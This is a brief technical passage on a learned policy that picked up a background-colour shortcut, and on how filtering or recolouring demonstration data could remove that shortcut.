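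The program did not need background colour specified as the problem, but the trial runs took place in front of the white background, where the shortcut caused failures. Runs in which the shortcut always worked would not have exposed it. The tests used the same background, so they do not show how the new policy would perform with another colour.

Filtering also needs counterexamples in the original data, and recordings of the original CoinRun levels would not contain any. The data from the two benches contain some, but balancing the positions only by removing demonstrations would keep just 20 of every 100, ten with the target on each side. Recolouring the table could keep all 100 if someone knew that the colour was irrelevant.
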